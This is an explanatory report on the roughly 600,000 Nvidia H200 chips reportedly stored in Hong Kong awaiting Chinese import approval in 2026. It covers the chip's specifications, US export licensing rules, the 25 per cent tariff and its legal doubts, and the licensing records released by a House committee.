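# The 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips held in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval

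## What was reported in November 2026, and what an H200 is

The H200 is a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia designs for building and running artificial intelligence models. On 5 November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of these chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go on to mainland China. The Chinese government had not approved imports on that scale. Hong Kong is part of China but has its own customs territory, so goods can reach the city without entering the mainland.

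The United States barred H200 exports to China until December 2025, when President Donald Trump cleared sales to approved Chinese customers. A chip bound for the mainland now needs both an export licence from Washington and import approval from Beijing. Reuters described chips that lacked the import approval.

### The claims and the people behind them

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reproduces the full Reuters text. Almost everything new in it comes from Reuters' unnamed sources, and the number of sources varies by claim.

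Two people familiar with the matter gave the figure of 600,000. Nobody had published the size of the stockpile before.

Three people said China had let in some H200s in recent months. One of them said several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. If "several" means three to five, the total is 30,000 to 50,000 chips, equivalent to 5 to 8 per cent of those waiting in Hong Kong. The figure has some support from a Financial Times report, relayed in August by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, although in that account Beijing wanted the hardware to stay outside the mainland. Companies can obtain chips without bringing them into the mainland, so the 10,000 figure may overstate imports.

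Three people also said, without giving figures, that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. These sales are part of the unofficial market, outside Nvidia's authorised supply.

Reuters did not say how far these groups overlap, so the claims could come from as few as three people or as many as eight. It also gave no hint of where they work, which matters for the 600,000 figure. Someone at a freight company or distributor could have seen stock records for all the chips, while someone at a single Chinese buyer would know that buyer's order and have heard the rest second-hand.

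None of the eight organisations that could have confirmed or corrected the story replied to Reuters. Nvidia knows how many H200s it has sold for delivery to China. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's state planning body, reportedly approves H200 purchases one by one. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees China's electronics and telecommunications industries, and the Hong Kong government runs the city's customs service. The other four are Chinese companies that want computing power: Alibaba, which runs online shops and a large cloud business; ByteDance, the company behind TikTok; Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat; and DeepSeek, a start-up that develops AI models.

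Emarat Al Youm's *600 ألف شريحة إنفيديا عالقة في هونغ كونغ بانتظار موافقة صينية* (2026) is an Arabic version of the story published the same day, and ServerNews' *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026) is a Russian retelling published a day later. Both take their facts from Reuters, so they add no evidence for the 600,000 figure, which still comes from two people.

### What Reuters did not establish

Three basic facts about the stockpile are missing, including who owns it. The chips could belong to Nvidia, a distributor, a server maker, or Chinese companies that have already paid for them. The owner bears the loss if the chips never move and has the most say over whether they go somewhere else.

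The arrival date is also missing, but testimony from the summer narrows it down. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler testified before the US House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that grants export licences. According to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), another Reuters story, he told the committee that H200 exports to China had begun but were "minimal" so far. Quaggin (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post's report on the hearing, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, that the "very few" chips Kessler spoke of included those sent to Hong Kong.

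If Kessler was right, nearly all of the 600,000 chips arrived in the 114 days between the hearing and the Reuters report, or more than 5,000 a day. That is fast but not absurd for a company of Nvidia's size. Other explanations could also reconcile the two accounts. Kessler was talking about shipments made under licences, so his count would exclude chips that reached Hong Kong another way. BIS may also have been using figures that were some weeks old, or the two people may have overstated the number of chips.

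Finally, Reuters wrote only of "chips", without specifying their physical form. Nvidia sells the H200 in two versions, one that goes onto a shared board with other H200s and one that plugs into an ordinary server as a card. If the chips are already inside eight-chip servers, the stockpile consists of 75,000 machines. At roughly 130 kilograms each, the weight of Nvidia's own model, they would total nearly 10,000 tonnes. Loose modules would take up far less room, but somebody would still have to build servers around them before they could be used.

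### What the chip does

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU. A GPU carries out thousands of simple calculations at once, whereas an ordinary computer processor works through complicated instructions a few at a time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images on screens, but the same design also suits AI. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and using the model means repeatedly multiplying large grids of those numbers.

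Training is the computation that creates the model. The chips process a piece of text, and the model predicts what comes next. The chips then compare the prediction with the real continuation, calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this across trillions of words, with thousands of chips working on one model for weeks or months. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model for users. The parameters no longer change, and the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An H200 can do both jobs. The difference matters for the stockpile because Chinese officials have reportedly been more willing to accept H200s for training than for inference.

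Memory is the H200's selling point. Nvidia lists 141 gigabytes of it on each chip, and the chip can read from that memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, a rate that engineers call bandwidth. A worked example shows why both figures count. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and store each parameter in 16 bits, which is two bytes:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

The model just fits on one H200, with almost nothing to spare. To produce a single token, the chip has to read every parameter from memory once:

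140 gigabytes ÷ 4.8 terabytes per second ≈ 29 milliseconds

The arithmetic for that token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which the chip can do in about 0.14 milliseconds at its full 16-bit speed. A chip that serves one user at a time therefore spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for data from memory. Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for each of them. Each user takes up some memory, so a chip with more memory can serve more users at once. In Nvidia's own comparison, the H200 ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at 1.9 times the speed of its predecessor, the H100, handling 32 requests at once where the H100 handled eight.

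Two different figures circulate for the H200's arithmetic rate. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion calculations per second) for 16-bit numbers. That rate assumes "structural sparsity", a technique in which half of the parameters are zero in a regular pattern and the chip skips them. Most training does not work that way. *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, a product guide from the computer maker Lenovo, lists 990 teraFLOPS without sparsity and 1,979 with it. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process, the rates double to 1,979 and 3,958. The figure 1,979 can therefore refer to 16-bit work with sparsity or 8-bit work without it, and comparisons between chips can easily mislead if only one figure counts sparsity.

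Each chip draws up to 700 watts in its main version and up to 600 in the plug-in card.

### The eight-chip server and the software

Companies usually run H200s in servers that hold eight of them on one board, joined by NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between chips. NVLink moves 900 gigabytes per second to and from each chip, about seven times as much as the standard connector inside a server. Training depends on fast links because chips that share a model must keep exchanging results, and a slow link leaves them idle.

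Nvidia's own version of this machine is the *DGX H200*. Its eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a model of about 500 billion parameters at 16 bits. The server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. The eight H200s use at most 5.6 kilowatts of that, and the rest goes to the two Intel processors, networking equipment, storage and cooling. Lenovo and other manufacturers also sell eight-chip H200 servers. The unofficial market price that Reuters quoted was for an eight-chip server, not a single chip.

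H200 buyers also get Nvidia's software, which includes programs that divide work among the chips in a cluster and versions of common AI tools tuned for Nvidia hardware. These are built on CUDA, the platform developers use to write code for Nvidia chips. Engineers at Chinese AI companies have been writing CUDA code for years, and moving to a Chinese processor means adapting and retesting that code and often accepting slower results for a time. Reuters reported in November that the H200 has capabilities Chinese alternatives have yet to match, and that it is especially useful for training when combined with Nvidia's software.

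### An older chip that buyers still want

Nvidia (2023) announced the H200, a Hopper-generation chip, on 13 November 2023, almost exactly three years before the stockpile became public. Nvidia has since introduced Blackwell, an improved version called Blackwell Ultra, and Rubin, which is now moving into full production. Nvidia's web page for its current eight-chip boards lists these three newer families but no longer includes the H200.

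The table compares the chips using figures without sparsity. Nvidia publishes the Blackwell figures for whole boards, so the table divides each board's total by eight. The Rubin figures are preliminary.

| Chip | Generation | Memory | 16-bit rate (teraFLOPS) | 8-bit rate (teraFLOPS) | NVLink, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | Hopper | 141 GB | 990 | 1,979 | 0.9 TB/s |
| B200 | Blackwell | about 175 GB | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1.8 TB/s |
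| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | about 260 GB | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1.8 TB/s |
| Rubin | Rubin | 288 GB | 4,000 | 17,500 | 3.6 TB/s |

A B200 calculates a little more than twice as fast as an H200 at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision. A Rubin chip calculates four times as fast as an H200 at 16 bits and nearly nine times as fast at 8 bits, and it reads its memory more than four times as fast. The newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which speeds up inference further. Nvidia lists no 4-bit rate for the H200.

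By the standards of an American laboratory, then, the stockpile is ageing equipment. But the H200 does well against the other chips a Chinese company can buy within US rules, which are Chinese processors and weaker Nvidia products made to comply with the export controls. Washington still bans direct exports of the main Blackwell line to China, as Quaggin noted.

### Permission, demand and no delivery

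The US government has conditionally agreed to sales of the H200 to China, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy it. There is also good evidence of demand. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called Chinese demand for the chip strong, in remarks carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Huang has an incentive to overstate demand, but prices on the unofficial market also suggest that buyers are still interested. One person told Reuters that asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China had roughly tripled in a year.

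The US government allows the sale and Chinese companies want the chips, but most of them are held in Hong Kong. Reuters attributed this to Beijing's reluctance to depend more heavily on American technology. That plausibly explains why Beijing would refuse the imports, but not why anyone would send 600,000 chips to Hong Kong before Beijing had agreed to take them. Huang's January remarks may explain the shipments. He said Nvidia did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing and would treat purchase orders from Chinese companies as the sign of approval. If Nvidia kept to that approach, chips could have left the factory on the basis of an order alone, months before any Chinese official had to decide whether to let them in.

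## How the United States permits H200 exports to China

Nvidia could not lawfully send an H200 to China without a US export licence, and for the chip's first two years it had almost no chance of getting one. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and later rules widened the restrictions, according to *Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. BIS reviewed H200 applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless it saw a strong reason to approve. In August 2025 Trump agreed to lift a ban on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, in return for a share of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 he announced a similar arrangement for the H200, with a payment of 25 per cent to the US government. According to one person familiar with the deliberations, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI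 Gains* (2025), he did so because he had concluded that the security risk was lower. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, already offered AI systems with comparable performance, the person said. BIS then turned the announcement into a regulation, which took effect on 15 January 2026.

### Which chips qualify

That regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moves some chips from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

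TPP combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each of these consists of one multiplication and one addition, and data sheets already count them as two operations, which accounts for the 2 in the formula. In practice, then, TPP is the data-sheet rate in teraFLOPS multiplied by the number of bits. The H200 gives almost the same answer at either precision:

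16-bit: 990 × 16 = 15,840

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding in the 16-bit rate. The H200 reaches about 75 per cent of the TPP limit, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is about 74 per cent of the bandwidth limit.

The H200 stays under the TPP limit only because the definition counts rates without sparsity. With sparsity, its 8-bit rate of 3,958 teraFLOPS would give a TPP of 31,664, which is over the limit. The newer B200 exceeds the limit even without sparsity, because its TPP is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. The limits are probably set well above the H200's figures because they also have to admit AMD's MI325X, a faster chip that the rule names as another example.

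### What the exporter must certify

Even for exports under the limits, BIS keeps the presumption of denial unless the exporter supplies nine certifications or commits to supplying them before the chips leave.

The first three conditions protect American customers. Nvidia must tell BIS how many H200s it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States, list the chip's main specifications and explain any changes to them since launch. It must also show that the exports will not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, or take factory capacity away from chips for US users. Taken literally, this means a late Blackwell delivery to a US customer could block an H200 shipment to China. CSIS sees little conflict in practice, because the H200 and Nvidia's newest chips have distinct supply chains.

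Under the third certification, exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to US customers since the chip's launch, measured in TPP. Every H200 has the same TPP, so Nvidia may send China one chip for every two it has sold for use in America. Exporting 600,000 would require at least 1.2 million American sales. BIS receives the American figure with each application, but the rule doesn't require anyone to publish it. The cap will rise very little if US customers mostly buy newer chips.

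The cap could apply to each licence separately or to all licences combined. The law firm Covington (2026) describes it as a limit on exports "under the license", which might allow total exports under several licences to exceed half of US sales. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau, which suggests a running total across all licences. That also seems the more natural reading of a cap.

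Five more certifications cover who will use the chips and for what. Nvidia must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party to the sale may be under certain US sanctions or on the Entity List, Commerce's register of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive US goods. Organisations in either group are also barred from using the chips remotely.

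Several of the rule's conditions cover remote use, because a company can rent time on a chip over the internet without taking delivery of it. The Chinese recipient must describe how it checks its customers' identities, and Nvidia passes that description to BIS. Nvidia must also list any intended remote customers from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, including companies whose parent is based in one of those places. If the recipient rents out computing power, it may not give the parameters of a model trained on the chips to any user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. It also may not let a prohibited organisation use such a model remotely. Finally, Nvidia must describe the physical security at the site.

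The ban on military users relies on Commerce's definitions and lists, so it doesn't cover every company that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. BIS has approved sales to Alibaba, Tencent and others on the Pentagon's separate list of such companies, according to an Associated Press story that Broadband Breakfast published as *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

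The ninth certification requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the application states. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, must not belong to a Chinese group and may have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It may test a representative sample from each batch. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), described this as a check on "performance and security", but the rule lists only performance figures, such as TPP and memory bandwidth.

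The laboratory test is the strongest safeguard because an independent party conducts it in the United States. The assurances about users depend largely on what the Chinese customer tells Nvidia. BIS says it will confirm "relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't establish a programme of inspections in China. An application that meets every requirement still receives only case-by-case review and can be refused.

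### Why the chips must leave from the United States

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. An H200 shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China is still subject to the presumption of denial. Such a shipment falls under US export controls, which cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content.

BIS gave no separate reason for limiting the policy to chips that depart from the United States, but the likely reason is the payment Trump wanted. The laboratory needs only a sample, so the testing requirement alone would bring just a few chips from each batch into the country. Under the limit, every chip has to enter the country first, and customs officers can charge duty on all of them. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) quotes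 media reports that collecting duty is "widely accepted" as the purpose of the US-based review.

The presumption of denial also still applies to transfers within China. A Chinese company that wanted to resell licensed H200s to another Chinese company would need new permission under this stricter standard.

The same standard applies to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, so Nvidia has a better chance of a licence to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai than to the same company's data centre in Malaysia. Beijing, however, reportedly wanted the hardware outside the mainland. Hong Kong can satisfy both governments because US export law counts the city as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

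### One chip's route, and the 25 per cent tariff

The chipmaker TSMC manufactures H200s for Chinese customers in Taiwan. According to the technology news site Tom's Hardware, the chips then go to the United States, where they are inspected and the government collects the 25 per cent duty, before going on to China. After the inspection and before the chips leave the United States, the exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS.

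Trump imposed the duty on 14 January 2026, a day after BIS released its rule, through the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The proclamation defines the taxed chips by two pairs of technical ranges. It does not name the H200, but the chip fits the first pair.

| Measure | H200 | Limit for case-by-case review | Tariff bracket |
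|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 15,832 | below 21,000 | 14,000 to 17,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | below 6,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |

The second pair of ranges is 20,800 to 21,100 in TPP and 5,800 to 6,200 gigabytes per second in memory bandwidth. It was evidently written to cover AMD's MI325X, which is named alongside the H200 in the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). The B200, with a TPP of 36,000, falls outside both pairs and is therefore not subject to the tariff.

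The duty is 25 per cent of the imported article's declared value. If an importer declared an H200 at a hypothetical $20,000, the duty would be $5,000, or $3 billion for 600,000 chips. The tariff also covers articles that contain a qualifying chip, so the duty on a finished server would depend on the value of the whole machine, including its ordinary processors and storage. The declared value may differ from the price the Chinese customer pays, which many people understood to be the basis for the 25 per cent Trump announced.

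American buyers mostly avoid the tariff. Trump exempted chips for US data centres, which the proclamation defines as sites with more than 100 megawatts of new demand for AI work. He also exempted chips for repairs, research, start-ups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. The tariff also applies to companies that bring these chips into the United States and then sell them to customers in foreign countries other than China, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). These companies can usually avoid it by shipping directly from Asia, but the BIS rule effectively denies that option to anyone selling to China.

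Under US customs law, companies can normally get a refund, known as drawback, of most of the duty on goods they import and then export again. The proclamation rules this out. The importer owes the duty when the chip enters the United States, not when it reaches a Chinese data centre. If the chips in Hong Kong came by the licensed route, the US government has already collected the duty, whether or not Beijing ever lets them in, and their owners cannot recover it by sending the chips elsewhere.

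### Why Washington taxes the import and not the export

A fee on each export would have been simpler, but it faced two legal obstacles. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, also forbids charging a fee in connection with an export licence application. Fortune (2025) reported in August that lawyers had already raised the constitutional problem over the H20 deal. A tariff on imports avoids both prohibitions, at least in form.

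Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods if the Commerce Secretary investigates and finds that they threaten national security. The Secretary opened an investigation into semiconductors in April 2025 and reported on 22 December. He found that the United States uses roughly a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. The Supreme Court gave Section 232 tariffs some support in February 2026. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, it held that a different law, on economic emergencies, does not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

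It is much less clear that this tariff adjusts imports in the sense Congress meant. The Congressional Research Service notes that the chips would probably never enter the United States if BIS did not require it, so critics could accuse the government of creating imports in order to tax them. The Secretary's finding was about American dependence on foreign factories, and taxing chips that pass through on their way to China does little to reduce that dependence. Peter Harrell, who served on President Biden's National Security Council staff, said the tariff would do "absolutely nothing" to encourage manufacturing in the United States and seemed to exist solely as a legal mechanism for taxing Nvidia's sales to China. His comments appear in a news report in World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* (2026).

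Defenders of the tariff can point out that it gives companies a reason to make chips in the United States, since chips made there would avoid the duty. Some chips for American use might also fall outside the exemptions and be subject to the duty, which would make it look less like a tax on exports. The Supreme Court has allowed general taxes that happen to fall on exported goods but has struck down taxes that directly burden exporting.

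The tariff's design counts against this defence. Its brackets fit the two chips that BIS had just made eligible for export to China, and its exemptions cover most conceivable American uses. White House staff secretary Will Scharf described it as a duty on chips "transshipped through the United States to other foreign countries" (Transport Topics, *Trump Backs Nvidia Deal With China, Adds Chip Tariff*). In economic terms, it is a charge for selling to China. *The Import Tariff That Acts Like an Export Tax* (Fritz, 2026) goes further and argues that the policy achieves exactly what the Constitution forbids.

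A court may never decide the question. Nvidia has the most obvious grievance but little reason to sue, because if it won, the government could stop issuing licences. According to the legal website Lawfare, others could bring a case, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, and American AI companies whose Chinese competitors get the chips. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked to see company records and did not seek to overturn the arrangement.

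### How BIS has handled applications

On 24 February 2026 David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). BIS had issued a first licence by mid-March. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee export controls, read it and warned that it could harm national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). Disclosure rules prevented them from explaining their concerns.

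Some of the delay came from within BIS. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* summarises Bloomberg's interviews with more than 20 people about the bureau. According to those interviews, BIS had lost about a fifth of its licensing staff, approvals were taking months, and Kessler, its head, insisted on examining nearly every application himself.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gave a different account in November 2026. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the technology news outlet that Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes the report, adds that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over the objections of other government departments.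 Stanciuc's summary includes no response from Kessler or the Commerce Department, and she wrote that her own outlet had not verified the claims.

Both accounts could be true. Bloomberg's sources described an understaffed bureau whose chief wanted to see everything, which would slow all applications. The same chief could later have prioritized the H200 applications. The second claim is more serious, but it comes from only two anonymous people, and its significance depends heavily on what the objections were. Other departments routinely comment on licence applications, and Commerce can approve one despite an objection, although the objecting department can appeal. Kessler may have overruled a minor complaint about paperwork or a warning that a buyer worked for the Chinese military.

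The closest thing to a reply came on 20 November, though it was about newly published House Foreign Affairs Committee figures on H200 licensing. A BIS spokesperson said the bureau's approach followed the January rule, with its "significant additional national security-related requirements". An Nvidia spokesperson said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Broadband Breakfast reported both statements. Nvidia's timetable is hard to reconcile with a rushed process, although a company accused of getting favours has reason to stress how long it waited. The committee's figures cannot settle the matter either, because they stop at 11 May and the people who spoke to The Information in November were describing "recent months".

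The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another rule that same week, in force from 19 November, which restricts data centres abroad that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. BIS unusually credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The day after the rule took effect, the BIS spokesperson still named the January rule as the basis for H200 licences, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions.

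## Who was licensed, and whether the numbers fit together

On 19 November 2026, two weeks after Reuters reported the stockpile, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published US government records of which Chinese companies could buy such chips. Export licence applications are normally confidential, but the committee's chairman, Florida Republican Brian Mast, released the records under a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. AsiaOne reported that Kessler, the head of BIS, said in July that his department had already given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

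The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and that BIS approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report on the documents, gives the exact figures. BIS had approved 21 applications covering 879,868 of the 3,444,160 chips requested. The records cover two models, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

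BIS marked the approved licences "Approved, not shipped" in the summary it compiled on 11 May 2026, so the records do not cover any later approvals or shipments.

The committee highlighted four buyers, including Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, and BYD, which makes electric cars. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military.

| Buyer | Chips approved by 11 May 2026 | On the Pentagon's list |
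|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | since January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | February 2026, withdrawn, then again from June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | February 2026, withdrawn, then again from June |
| BYD | 4,000 | February 2026, withdrawn, then again from June |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | – |
| Total | 879,868 | |

These may not be the four largest buyers, since more than two-thirds of the approved chips were for other companies. ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com also had US approval by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The committee's totals for the four do not separate Nvidia's chips from AMD's.

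BIS approved about 26 per cent of the chips requested. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that the approvals did not look indiscriminate (Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026). But the percentage is a poor measure of how strict BIS was. The requests may include the same demand twice, for instance if Nvidia and AMD both applied to supply one buyer. Some of the remaining applications may also have been pending in May.

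The reported figures for Tencent appear to conflict. J News Network reports that on 19 December 2025 Nvidia applied to send Tencent 445,000 H200s. According to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, BIS approved the requests for Tencent, Baidu and BYD in full and approved 75,000 of the 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba. But Tencent's approval was for 150,000 chips, not 445,000. Nvidia may have replaced its December application, which predates the January rule, with a smaller one, or ServerNews may have simplified what Bloomberg wrote.

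### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

The four companies in the table account for 272,000 chips, or 31 per cent of those approved. Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had carried out any serious national security review. His comments appear in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. He spoke of chips "sent to China", but the 31 per cent is a share of approvals, and BIS had recorded no shipments when it compiled the figures.

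The criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD because, according to ServerNews, they were not on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved their licences. The Pentagon added them in February 2026, withdrew the list, and named them again in June. The February list still made the Pentagon's opinion public before the May summary, so Commerce almost certainly knew of it. Tencent was already on the list when BIS approved its licence, and its 150,000 chips make up 17 per cent of the total.

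The January rule does not rely on the Pentagon's list, so the critics accuse BIS more of poor judgement than of breaking its rules. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS appeared to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny".

Besides citing the January rule, BIS told CNBC that several government agencies take part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information about denials and approvals. If the Pentagon was one of those agencies, it could have objected to sales to companies on its own list. It is unclear from the remarks Inquisitr reported whether the Pentagon objected.

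Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that BIS had authorised the limited shipments it made, and said it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Neither Nvidia nor Commerce explained why a company the Pentagon links to the Chinese military would be a safe customer.

Mast also raised concerns about other companies named in Nvidia's applications. The committee said that press reports had linked three of them, Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, to a risk of diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the approved user. All three appeared on more than one application. Mast called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies". According to CNBC, The New York Times had reported earlier in November that both had empty offices and connections to businesses under national security sanctions. Neither firm replied to CNBC.

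The committee also said that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application from Nvidia and AMD. If the Times is right about the two firms with empty offices, that rating is hard to defend for any application that involved them. But Mast said only that it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales to them. A firm named on an application may not have received a licence or any chips.

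### Why the reports count differently

The committee's figure of 21 approved applications is consistent with Reuters' count in May of about ten approved Chinese buyers. One company can appear on several applications, and the committee's total for Tencent includes its subsidiaries. Nvidia and AMD apply separately, and the 21 include AMD's applications, while Reuters counted H200 buyers.

Press accounts also differ on how many chips each buyer could have. Some gave a limit of 75,000, while the Financial Times reported a limit of 100,000 in August. The records show that the amount BIS approved varied by company. Alibaba's approval matches the lower figure, Tencent's is well above both, and Baidu's and BYD's are below both.

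The lower figure may have been a limit on each application or supplier rather than on each company. Tencent's total is exactly twice 75,000, and AMD's total of 300,000 is four times that number, but this is only a guess based on round numbers. The higher figure could reflect licences that BIS granted after 11 May. Reuters reported in July that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms were among the latest to get approval for Nvidia and AMD chips.

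### Nvidia's licences and the stockpile

The listed approvals cover 579,868 Nvidia chips and 300,000 AMD chips. The Nvidia total is within 4 per cent of the 600,000 chips reported in Hong Kong, but that alone doesn't show that they are the same chips.

No source shows that the approved chips are the ones held in Hong Kong, and the match between Nvidia's total and the stockpile figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The approved chips for buyers other than Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD total 607,868, which is even closer to 600,000. That total includes AMD chips, so the closer match is not a sign that those buyers own the stockpile. Nvidia's total is also from May, while the stockpile figure is from November, and at least some new approvals came in between.

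The licences help show whether the whole stockpile could have reached Hong Kong legally. Nvidia needs a US licence for every H200 it sends there, as it does for the mainland. Reuters' sources described about 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, plus perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 that large internet companies had obtained. If those are separate chips, Nvidia would have needed licences for 630,000 to 650,000, which is 50,000 to 70,000 more than BIS had approved by 11 May.

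BIS could have closed that gap with one more approval the size of Alibaba's. This is more likely if Kessler pressed staff for faster approvals, as The Information's sources claimed. The stockpile figure is also approximate, and a true number of 550,000 would remove most of the gap. It is therefore quite possible that the whole stockpile was licensed, but the published records do not cover all of it.

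### What had shipped by each date

Five figures from May to November describe different stages of the chips' journey.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 579,868 H200s approved, none shipped | BIS records |
| 14 July | "very few" shipped to the mainland or Hong Kong | Kessler, to Congress |
| 19 August | about 500,000 H200s held by Nvidia | Financial Times, via Tom's Hardware |
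| 25 October | $2.4 billion of sales to China in three months | Nvidia |
| 5 November | about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong | two people, to Reuters |

The first two fit together easily. Reuters also reported in May that no deliveries had taken place. Kessler told the committee in July there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents", and he called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin reported. "Equivalents" presumably refers to AMD's chip. Kessler gave no number, so he could have meant hundreds of chips or tens of thousands.

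The August figure comes from the Financial Times, which, according to Tom's Hardware, reported that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. This looks harder to reconcile with Kessler's July testimony, but Nvidia could have been holding the chips in Taiwan or the United States, in which case they would not count as exports. If all of them were in Hong Kong by 19 August, and Kessler was right in July, they would have had to arrive at a rate of nearly 14,000 a day.

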